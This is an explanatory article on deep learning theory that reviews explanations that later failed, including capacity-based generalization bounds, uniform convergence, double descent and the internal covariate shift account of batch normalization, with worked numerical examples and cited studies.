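# Explanations of deep learning that later failed, and what they imply for current ones

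## What does a theory of deep learning explain, and how can it be wrong?

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, and it underlies most of today's well-known AI systems, from image classifiers to chatbots. Engineers have usually found by trial and error that a technique helps, and researchers have then proposed a reason. Several of the most influential explanations have not lasted. Researchers have held that networks predict well on new data because their capacity to fit data is limited, because training settles in flat regions, or because networks compress their inputs. They have credited successful training to steadier inputs for each layer and to subnetworks whose random starting weights happened to suit the task. They have also modelled very wide networks as a simpler method whose mathematics they could solve. Later work refuted some of these claims, found others too loosely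 worded to test, and showed that others hold only under conditions that practical networks do not meet.

Deep learning produced working technology before it had a theory to explain it. Other fields have done something similar. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, and trial and error played a large part in the first airplanes, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore probably draws too sharp a contrast between deep learning and the traditional sciences, where he says reliable technology typically grew out of theoretical understanding. But a field that builds the technology first produces many explanations after the fact, and it can go a long time without checking them.

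### Training and generalization

A neural network is a function, f(x; w). The input x might be the pixel values of an image, and the output a guess at what the image shows. The weights w are adjustable numbers, and the largest networks have billions of them. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights start out random, so an untrained network's guesses are worthless.

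Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, L(w), a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of training examples. The basic procedure is gradient descent. At each step the computer works out the gradient ∇L(w), which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. Calculating the gradient over all the training examples at every step takes a lot of computation, so practitioners almost always estimate it from a small random batch of examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. The number of examples in the batch is the batch size. If practitioners double both the learning rate and the batch size and take half as many steps, training often follows nearly the same path. Learning rate and batch size are hyperparameters,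 meaning settings that people choose and training does not change. So are depth, the number of layers, and width, the number of units in each layer.

Users care about a low training loss only as a means to generalization, which is how well a trained network performs on data it was not trained on. Researchers estimate generalization by holding some examples back as a test set. The generalization gap is the network's error on new data minus its error on its training data, so a classifier that mislabels 1% of its training images and 6% of new ones has a gap of five percentage points. Many modern networks are overparameterized, which means they have more weights than they need to fit the training data exactly. Many different settings of the weights then give a near-perfect training score, and researchers cannot tell from that score which settings generalize.

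### The loss landscape and sharpness

Researchers often picture the training loss as a surface over all possible settings of the weights, called the loss landscape, and training as a walk downhill. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from this picture, although a drawing can show only a few dimensions and the real landscape has one for every weight. A local minimum is a point from which every small move leads uphill, though it may not be the lowest point overall. Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises around a point, and flatness is its opposite.

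A model with one weight, w, shows how sharpness is measured and why it matters for training. Let the loss be L(w) = ½aw² with a > 0, a parabola with its minimum at zero. Sharpness is the second derivative (the curvature), which here is a. A larger a means a narrower valley. The gradient is aw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η > 0 changes w to w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by |1 − ηa|, so the distance shrinks only if a < 2/η.

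When a = 20, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by −0.8 at each step. The weight overshoots to the other side each time, but after ten steps only about a tenth of the original distance remains. A learning rate of 0.11 makes the factor −1.2, and after ten steps the weight is about six times as far away as it began. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses these numbers in a two-dimensional example whose second direction has a curvature of 1. Both learning rates converge along that gentler direction, so whether training diverges depends only on the steep one.

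With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in weight space, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, which is the greatest curvature in any direction. Other measures are also called sharpness, and some disputes over sharpness are about which measure to use.

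The loss of a real network is not a parabola, and it behaves differently during training. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set, the sharpness climbed to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, this threshold was 200. Once the sharpness crossed it, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, as the parabola predicts, and after some 215 steps the loss spiked. Then, contrary to the parabola, the loss resumed falling, unevenly but steadily over longer stretches. In another run, the researchers cut the learning rate partway through from 2/200 to 2/300, and the sharpness immediately began to climb again, stopping only near the new threshold. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) likewise describes large-scale training as often exceeding the quadratic limit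 without instability. Theorists now understand part of the reason. Simon and colleagues describe work showing that, on a surface that is not quadratic, the swinging itself pushes the weights toward flatter regions. Nobody yet has a quantitative account of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

### What there is to explain

Anyone with a network's weights and data can compute each output and each update exactly. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, grant that this calculation is a perfect explanation of a kind, since it predicts everything the network will do. But it provides no general principle. A useful explanation has to be much shorter than the calculation and has to hold for other networks too.

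A theory of deep learning may try to explain why training succeeds. Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts, and simple examples suggest that it should get stuck in poor local minima. In large networks it rarely does, and many researchers concluded that poor minima hardly exist. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) showed that such minima do exist. They trained a linear classifier, a model without hidden layers, to a loss of 1.57 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. They then set the weights of a multilayer network to closely reproduce this weak classifier and trained it from there. The loss stayed at 1.57, whereas from an ordinary random start it fell to about 0.006. A theory of training therefore has to explain why the usual starting points and training methods avoid poor minima.

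Success in training does not by itself explain why a network generalizes to new data. A lookup table that stores every training example has no training error but is useless on anything new. According to a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, "deep learning theory" around 2016 mainly meant work on explaining generalization. Theorists sought generalization bounds, which guarantee that test error will exceed training error by no more than an amount that depends on the number of examples and on some measure of the network's complexity.

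A theory can also explain what a trained model computes. Two classifiers can have the same test error but classify images in different ways. Nguyen cites the finding that image classifiers recognize cows much more readily against grass than on a beach, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect pasture. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal parts and how they combine to produce its behaviour. Simon and colleagues compare it to biology and their own study of the training process to physics.

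*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) divides the subject differently, adding the question of which functions a network can represent efficiently, whether or not training finds them. Under any division, evidence for an answer to one question does not carry over to another. A proof that training converges may not show whether the result generalizes, and a correct description of a model's internal parts may not explain how training produced them.

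### How an explanation fails

The simplest way an explanation can fail is by making a false causal claim. Weight decay is a training method that pulls weights toward zero by penalizing large ones. Its traditional justification is that networks with small weights generalize better. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by replacing the penalty with one that pulled the overall size of the weights toward a target slightly larger than weight decay had produced. If small weights caused the benefit, accuracy should have dropped. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, a standard image network, averaged 93.46% accuracy without weight decay, 94.06% with it and 94.86% with the larger target. The differences are small, but they are many times the standard error over ten runs, and two other architectures also did best with the larger target. Some control over the size of the weights may still matter, but these results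 contradict the claim that smaller weights are always better.

Weight decay itself helped two of the three networks in the experiment. A method can work even when its explanation fails, because engineers keep a method for its measured performance, which does not depend on why anyone tried it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) likewise recommends batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals, but describes the original explanation for it as apparently invalid.

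An explanation can also be too vague to test. Batch normalization was originally said to work by reducing "internal covariate shift", but *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) observes that the term's loose definition makes the idea hard to falsify. The common belief that deep networks favour simple functions is vague too. "Simple" could refer to the length of the shortest program that computes the function, the size of a circuit that computes it, or the size of the network's weights, and Simon and colleagues report that researchers have made the belief precise only in highly specific settings. Until its defenders choose a measure, they can call almost any function that a network learns simple. Vague ideas can still be useful as hunches. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) commends the paper that introduced dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during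 training, for confining its speculation about sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation".

An explanation can also be wrong because it treats a correlation as a cause. If the deeper networks in a collection generalize better and also score lower on a proposed measure of complexity, the measure will predict generalization even if what it measures has no effect on generalization. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 networks to examine over 40 such measures. They also considered a hypothetical measure that tracked depth perfectly but ordered networks of equal depth at random. On a scale where 1 means that a measure ranks all networks in the order of their generalization gaps and 0 means no relation, it scored 0.362. When they compared only networks that differed in a single hyperparameter, and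 averaged over seven hyperparameters, the score fell to 0.11.

Even such averages can make a measure look better than it is. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined each measure's worst case and found that, for every measure, there was some change to the training set-up under which it always got the direction of the effect on generalization wrong. Jeffares and van der Schaar parodied such measures by counting how many of a network's weights round to prime numbers. The count tracked test performance through double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as networks grow, and grokking, in which generalization appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Nobody thinks prime numbers cause either phenomenon, but a more plausible quantity with the same record might well have been accepted as an explanation.

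Mathematical proof prevents some of these errors, but a theorem can be true while its assumptions do not hold in practice. Theorists have proved that every local minimum is a global one in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers. Goldblum and colleagues constructed a local minimum that was not global, but they did so in a network with ReLUs, so it contradicts only the extension of the result to practical networks. Similarly, the rule that gradient descent diverges once sharpness exceeds 2/η is exact for a convex parabola but unreliable for neural networks. The most elaborate case is the neural tangent kernel, which describes training exactly for certain infinitely wide networks whose internal features stay fixed. Zhao adds that a generalization bound may be valid but too loose to be informative. According to Jiang and colleagues, almost all the bounds available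 in 2019 were vacuous for deep learning tasks, meaning that they allowed so much error that they ruled nothing out.

Finally, an explanation may correctly describe an effect other than the one it was meant to explain. The plateau of sharpness at 2/η during training is among the most regular findings about neural networks, but citing it would not explain why they generalize. Cohen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that sharpness, as they define it, is connected to generalization, and Simon and colleagues still list the link between the two as an open problem. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that grokking appears mainly on small algorithmic data sets, and that researchers have had to induce it on other kinds of data by greatly enlarging the initial weights. Even an excellent theory of grokking might therefore reveal little about how large language models generalize, though it could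 still serve as a test for broader theories.

"Proved wrong" describes some of these failures better than others. It is accurate when an experiment contradicts a definite causal claim. When a claim is vague, critics can only show that something else is enough to explain the method's success, or that nobody can say what to measure. A theorem with unrealistic assumptions remains proved, but the inference from it to practice fails. A correlation may still hold when its causal interpretation is in doubt, and further experiments may show that it was causal after all. An explanation can fail in more than one of these ways and still be partly true. Refuting one explanation also does not establish its rival because, as Nguyen notes, several plausible explanations often fit the same behaviour, and researchers propose many of them only after they have seen it.

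## Why did counting a network's capacity fail to predict generalization?

For decades, the standard explanation of why a trained model works on new data was that it could learn only a limited set of functions. Such a model is unlikely to be able to fit random noise, so if it fits its training data, it has probably found a real pattern. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of prediction from samples, formalized this idea. Its theorems remain correct, but for deep networks, their bounds on the error on new data are too loose to guarantee anything useful.

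### The classical bound

Suppose someone picks a classifier before seeing any data. Its error on n random examples is like an opinion poll result, and will probably be close to its true error, meaning its expected error on new data from the same source. Training undermines this reasoning because it picks a classifier that does well on those same examples, and out of many candidates some will do well by luck. The classical solution is uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error is close to true error for every function in the model class at once. A network's model class is every function it can compute with some setting of its weights, so the guarantee covers whichever one training finds.

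A larger class gives luck more chances, which weakens the guarantee. For a class of N functions, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A small version of the image classifier Inception has 1,649,402 weights. If each weight occupies 32 bits, the network can compute at most 2^52,780,864 functions. For a network trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the standard bound based on the number of functions allows test error to exceed training error by about 19. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing the allowed gap to 1 would take more than 18 million training images.

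Many of the functions in that count are nearly identical, so theorists use subtler measures of a class's richness, or capacity. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points in a plane in all eight ways, provided the points do not lie on one line, but they cannot divide any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Capacity need not match the number of parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

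For ReLU networks, however, capacity grows with size. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC dimension attainable with W weights in L layers grows roughly in proportion to W × L × log W. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) notes that the usual bounds then need at least as many training examples as weights to be informative. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network with 72 units in its first layer already has more weights than training images. The small Inception network has 33 weights for every training image.

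Rademacher complexity measures capacity by how well a class can fit coin flips. Give each training input xᵢ a random label σᵢ, either +1 or −1, find the function h in the class that agrees with the labels best, and average the agreement over many sets of flips:

R = E[ maxₕ (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

A single fixed function scores 0 on average. A class that can reproduce any labels scores 1, and the resulting bound is useless.

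### Networks that fit random labels

Defenders of the classical account had a reasonable reply. A network may be able to compute a vast number of functions, but stochastic gradient descent might reach only a small subset of them, and a bound for that subset could be informative. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, put this to the test. They replaced the label of every training image with a random one, so that there was nothing to learn, and trained standard networks with the same settings as before. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. These are their results without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images:

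| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Memorizing the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights can, in principle, reproduce any labels on n points with d coordinates. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights.

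The CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, images and training method, but the generalization gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Neither VC dimension nor Rademacher complexity depends on the true labels, so neither can differ between the two runs. A bound based on them must also hold for random labels, so it has to allow a gap of about 90 points and cannot explain a gap of 14. The same objection applies to uniform stability, a worst-case measure of how much replacing one example changes a training algorithm's result. The objection does not apply to measures that use the trained weights, since those weights differ between the runs.

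Explicit regularization, the restraints that practitioners deliberately add to training, did not account for the difference either. Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation raised Inception V3's test accuracy on ImageNet from 59.80% to 77.84%, but even 59.80% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With weight decay and dropout, the network still memorized 91.18% of the random labels.

### The limits of uniform convergence

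Theorists responded with bounds that depend on what training does to the weights, such as how far it moves them from their starting values. The idea predates the random-label experiments. Dziugaite and Roy recall that Peter Bartlett showed in the 1990s that the size of the weights can matter more than their number in large networks with small weights.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that these newer bounds could grow with more training data even as test error fell. They trained five-layer networks on increasing amounts of MNIST data, updating the weights after every example. Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, while two prominent bounds grew roughly as n^0.68. At those rates, ten times as much data cuts the error by nearly two-thirds and makes the bounds almost five times as large. The problem was less severe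 with larger batches, so it depends partly on the training set-up.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no refinement of uniform convergence would help. Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few informative coordinates and very many that contain only noise. Training gives it correct weights on the informative coordinates. Its weights on the noisy coordinates are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label (+1 or −1). In their set-up, the informative coordinates always add 4 to the score for the correct label. On a training example, the noisy coordinates add about 32 more, because the weights include that example's own noise. On a new example they add almost nothing, because unrelated noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The classifier therefore labels almost all new examples correctly.

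Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the score for the correct label to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence requires every function that training might produce to have similar errors on all typical data sets, but this classifier has a true error near 0 and an error of 100% on the reversed set. The guarantee is therefore nearly vacuous, even for a model class containing only functions that training finds and that generalize well.

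Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the trained network misclassified every moved point.

These data are artificial, and the proof does not cover training with explicit regularization. It also concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can be above or below true error. A blog post, *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, reports that two later papers avoided the problem by using an auxiliary class of functions. In the linear example, deleting the noisy weights leaves a simple classifier with a good bound, though Nagarajan and Kolter object that this would not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes. Their result does not contradict the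 classical theorem that learning from every possible data source requires uniform convergence. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, uniform convergence may still be unable to explain how one algorithm performs on one source.

### Double descent

Capacity theory also guided the choice of a model's size. Textbooks drew test error as a U-shaped curve, because a model with too few parameters misses real patterns and one with too many fits noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". They added parameters past the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. Test error peaked near the threshold and then fell again, typically below the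 lowest point of the U, a pattern they named double descent. For a network with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 MNIST digits, the peak came at around 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

The explanation is easiest to follow in a model that adds up fixed random features and learns only their coefficients. With as many features as training examples, there is generally just one exact fit, and it may need huge coefficients that cancel at the training points but make the function swing widely between them. With more features, infinitely many solutions fit, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest coefficients. In an example with ten data points, going from 40 features to 4,000 cut a scaled measure of the coefficients' overall size from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve became smoother. Because test error peaks when the number of features is close to the number of examples,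 adding examples can also push a model of fixed size towards the peak and make it worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) analyses this effect.

Double descent was surprising partly because of the choice of horizontal axis. In an experiment with decision trees, Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree until it could grow no further, and then averaged more and more trees. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, varied tree size and the number of trees separately and found no second descent in either case. Switching earlier from enlarging the tree to adding trees moved the peak. When they plotted error against the effective number of parameters that a model uses on new inputs, the double descent curves for trees, boosting (which adds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors) and linear regression became ordinary U-shapes.

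Their analysis does not extend to deep networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes double descent in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong, both as the networks grow and as training continues. But Jeffares and van der Schaar note that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and that practitioners should not expect it when they stop training early. Belkin and colleagues themselves thought the classical curve might suit many ImageNet models, because they estimated that an exact fit could take a billion parameters. That estimate looks too high for classification, since the far smaller Inception V3 memorized 95% of random ImageNet labels.

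### What older theory can still explain

These experiments contradict the claim that deep networks generalize because their capacity is low, but they don't contradict any theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that low capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds for any source of data, but a model without that guarantee may still generalize well from particular data.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that theory never needed rethinking, because other long-established bounds already cover these effects. The bound for a finite class of N functions gives every function the same penalty, ln N. In a variant, the theorist gives each function h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data, and the penalty becomes ln(1/P(h)). If the weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe a function, the penalty depends on the length of the description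 and not on the size of the class. A huge network can therefore have a good bound if it fits the data and compresses well.

This version passes the random-label test. Anyone with the CIFAR-10 images could use a network that had memorized 50,000 random labels to recover them all, so describing the network almost always takes at least 166,000 bits. The penalty is then above 1 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network that fitted the true labels and compressed to 4,000 bits would have a penalty of about 0.17. Wilson cites a real bound of about that size by Lotfi and colleagues, who proved that, with at least 95% probability, a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6%. Non-vacuous bounds also exist for large language models. The compression has to be drastic, though. 4,000 bits is 500 bytes, while the small Inception network's raw weights take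 up more than six million bytes. If compression changes the network's outputs, the bound applies to the compressed network rather than the original.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a distribution of networks. The theorist fixes a distribution P over the weights before seeing the training data, then chooses another, Q, usually centred near the trained weights. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much Q differs from P. This penalty can be small when many settings around the trained weights work about equally well, because Q can then be broad. Dziugaite and Roy used this method to compute what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. On a two-class version of MNIST, they bounded the test error at 16–22%, whereas bounds from held-out data were about 3%. Their figures apply to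 a network that draws new weights from Q for every prediction, which is not how people use networks. Nagarajan and Kolter gave examples of networks that generalize even though their PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous.

Wilson's argument that the effects are not unique to deep learning is better supported. A degree-150 polynomial, with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x, fits simple data with a simple curve and can also fit pure noise perfectly. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces double descent to work from 1989 and 1990.

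It is less clear how much the bounds explain, because researchers compute them after training and they leave open why training finds a compressible network. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that stochastic gradient descent favours solutions with small weights, as it provably does in linear models, but they also found that small weights don't always explain generalization. When they preprocessed MNIST images for a linear model, the overall size of its weights rose from about 220 to 390 while its test error halved, from 1.2% to 0.6%. Wilson doubts that the training method is essential, citing experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low loss, which generalized competitively. Wilson's explanation is that compressible solutions take up far more of the weight space in larger networks, though exactly why remains an open question.

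Sterkenburg and colleagues find the argument incomplete even if networks do favour simple functions. The length of a function's description depends on the language used to write it, so a compression bound is tight only under an assumption about the data, namely that the functions that fit them are short in the chosen language. Classical theory needed no such assumption to limit the generalization gap, although it could guarantee low error only if the model class contained a good function. Wilson answers that real-world data also tend to have short descriptions. This empirical claim is plausible and has some experimental support, but the theorems do not prove it.

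## Does batch normalization work by reducing internal covariate shift?

Batch normalization lets engineers train deep networks in fewer steps and at higher learning rates, and within a few years of its introduction in 2015 most deep learning models used it. Its inventors designed it to reduce internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs caused by updates to earlier layers. Experiments in 2018 showed that the method works about as well when researchers make those distributions unstable. The best-known alternative explanation, that normalization makes the loss landscape smoother, is at most partly right, and nobody yet has a complete account.

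### What the method does

Take one unit in a hidden layer, and let x₁, …, xₘ be the values it computes for the m examples in a batch, before its nonlinear function. Batch normalization subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a scale γ and a shift β, which the network learns along with its weights:

μ = (1/m) Σ xᵢ

σ² = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

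yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. Suppose the unit computes 3, 9, 11 and 17 for a batch of four images. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, so the normalized values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the outputs are −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. With γ = 5 and β = 10, the outputs would be the original four numbers, so the network can undo the normalization if that lowers the loss. If an update to earlier layers doubled all four values and added 100, the normalized values would not change.

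With batch normalization, the output for one image depends on the other images in its batch. After training, engineers replace the batch's mean and variance with averages over the training data, so that each prediction depends only on its own input.

Gradient descent also has to account for the normalization. Suppose a unit adds an adjustable constant b and then subtracts the mean, but the gradient calculation ignores the subtraction. A step that raises b to reduce the loss raises the mean by the same amount, so the output doesn't change and the next step raises b again. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) reports that models blew up when the normalization was computed outside the gradient step. Its method makes the normalization part of the network.

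### The original argument

Covariate shift is an older term for a change in the distribution of a learning system's inputs, such as when someone trains a classifier on sharp photographs and uses it on blurred ones. Ioffe and Szegedy extended the idea to parts of a network. They divided a network into an earlier part, which turns the input into signals x, and a later part, which turns x into a prediction. A gradient step on the later part's weights is exactly the same as it would be if that part were a separate network with x as its input data. They reasoned that the later part should therefore benefit from anything that helps a separate network train, including a stable input distribution. But every update to the earlier part changes the distribution of x, so the later part has to keep readjusting.

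Ioffe and Szegedy expected internal covariate shift to be most harmful in networks that use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs. Updates to earlier layers can push a unit's inputs into the flat regions, where the gradient nearly vanishes and learning slows down. Researchers had known since the 1990s that networks train faster when their input data have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Ioffe and Szegedy proposed normalizing the inputs to every layer in the same way, and expected the steadier distributions to speed up training.

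Training did speed up. They added batch normalization to a version of Inception and trained it on ImageNet:

| Network | Initial learning rate | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalization and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with a higher learning rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

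The paper's best-known result, the same accuracy in 14 times fewer steps, comes from the third row. Normalization alone cut the number of steps by a factor of 2.3. The other changes in that row included a learning rate five times higher, no dropout, weaker weight decay and better shuffling of the examples. Much of the full speedup is still due to normalization, because it made the higher learning rate possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the original network's learning rate by the same factor, its weights grew beyond the largest number the computer could represent.

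Ioffe and Szegedy's direct evidence about covariate shift was much weaker. They trained a small network with three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units on MNIST, and plotted the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the inputs to one typical unit in the last hidden layer. The percentiles moved a lot during training without normalization and much less with it. This showed that normalization steadied a distribution and that normalized networks trained faster, but they never tested whether the steadier distribution caused the faster training. To do that, they would have had to vary the stability of the inputs while leaving the rest of the method in place. They also trained Inception with sigmoids, which reached 69.8% accuracy with normalization and never did better than chance without it. They took this as confirmation, but they had again compared networks with and without the whole method.

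### Making the inputs unstable

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift. They trained VGG, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 in three versions: without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise added to every activation after each normalization layer. The noise had a non-zero mean and a variance other than one, and both changed at every training step. The activation distributions in the noisy network were visibly less stable than those in the network without normalization. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with normalization alone, and much better than the one without normalization.

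The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all. Unstable inputs can therefore do harm, and normalization seems to protect a network against them, probably because each normalization layer removes much of the disturbance introduced before it. This protection is different from the benefit Ioffe and Szegedy proposed. They held that normalized networks train faster because their layers receive steadier inputs, but here a normalized network still trained faster when its layers received less steady inputs than usual.

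Santurkar and colleagues found the same with other ways of normalizing, which still subtracted the mean but divided by other measures of the activations' size, such as their average absolute value. The distributions shifted more with these variants than with no normalization, yet the networks trained about as well as with batch normalization. In a deep linear network, dividing by the average absolute value worked even better than batch normalization.

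A defender could reply that random noise differs from the shift that training produces, which comes from the network's own updates. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also measured how much those updates disturb later layers. Let G be the gradient for one layer's weights at some training step, and let G′ be the gradient for the same weights on the same batch after all the earlier layers have made their updates. They defined the layer's internal covariate shift as the size of the difference:

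shift = ‖G − G′‖

The shift is zero if updating the earlier layers doesn't change the layer's gradient. On this measure, normalized VGG networks had about as much internal covariate shift as unnormalized ones, and often more. The difference was largest in a 25-layer linear network, trained on all the data at once to exclude the effects of random batches and nonlinear functions. This network had almost no shift without normalization. When it was normalized, its gradients before and after the earlier layers were updated, G and G′, were nearly uncorrelated, yet it reached a much lower loss.

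The measure can be criticized because a network that learns faster may change its later layers' gradients more just by changing more, and because Ioffe and Szegedy had defined the shift by distributions, not gradients. But the explanation based on distributions had already failed the noise test. If internal covariate shift means instability in the mean and variance of a layer's inputs, reducing it is not why batch normalization speeds up training. The explanation might hold under a looser definition, but no one has shown that normalization reduces the shift in some other sense and that training improves as a result. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches the explanation, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls it complementary to the smoothness account.

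### A smoother loss landscape

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization helps because it makes the loss landscape smoother. A gradient is the slope at a single point, but gradient descent uses it for a whole step. If the slope changes quickly, a long step can end at a much higher loss. On a smoother surface the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, so engineers can use higher learning rates.

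Their main theorem compares two networks with identical weights, one of which has a normalization layer after some linear layer. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's outputs on a batch of m examples, and ĝ the corresponding gradient when the network normalizes those outputs. Then:

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × [ ‖g‖² − (1/m)(Σ gᵢ)² − (1/m)(Σ gᵢx̂ᵢ)² ]

The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would raise or lower all the outputs together, and the second is the part that would spread them out or draw them together. Normalization cancels both kinds of change, as it did when the four values in the example doubled and rose by 100, so neither can affect the loss. If g = (2, −1, 1, 2) and γ = σ for those four values, the squared length of the gradient falls from 10 to about 6. The guarantee weakens if γ is larger than σ, though Santurkar and colleagues found that σ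 tends to be large in practice.

They also measured the loss landscape by moving various distances along the gradient at each training step and recording how the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times as much in the unnormalized VGG network as in the normalized one.

Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, objected that the theorems explain too little. Greater smoothness can at best speed up gradient descent by a constant factor, and cannot turn a slow type of convergence into a fast one. The theorems also consider only one direction of the landscape at each point and hold γ and β fixed, whereas they are trained in real networks.

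One of the paper's minor lemmas is false. It stated that normalization gives training a better starting point, because the nearest optimal weights are at least as close to the initial weights as they are without it. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, found a counterexample with a single linear unit and three training examples. Without normalization, the optimal weights are (1, 3). If training starts there, the distance to the optimal weights is zero, so the lemma implies that (1, 3) is also optimal with normalization. It isn't, because the normalized network's loss still has a slope at that point. Their title claims more than the counterexample supports, since one case with γ fixed at 1 and β at 0 cannot show that normalization never improves a network's starting point. The counterexample also doesn't affect the smoothness theorems.

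### Sharpness during training

The more serious difficulty concerns the landscape that training crosses. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network with batch normalization on CIFAR-10, using a close approximation to gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The sharpness of the loss rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. By the rule for a parabola, stable training would have needed a learning rate below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and at least 16,622 steps. But the network finished training in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16.

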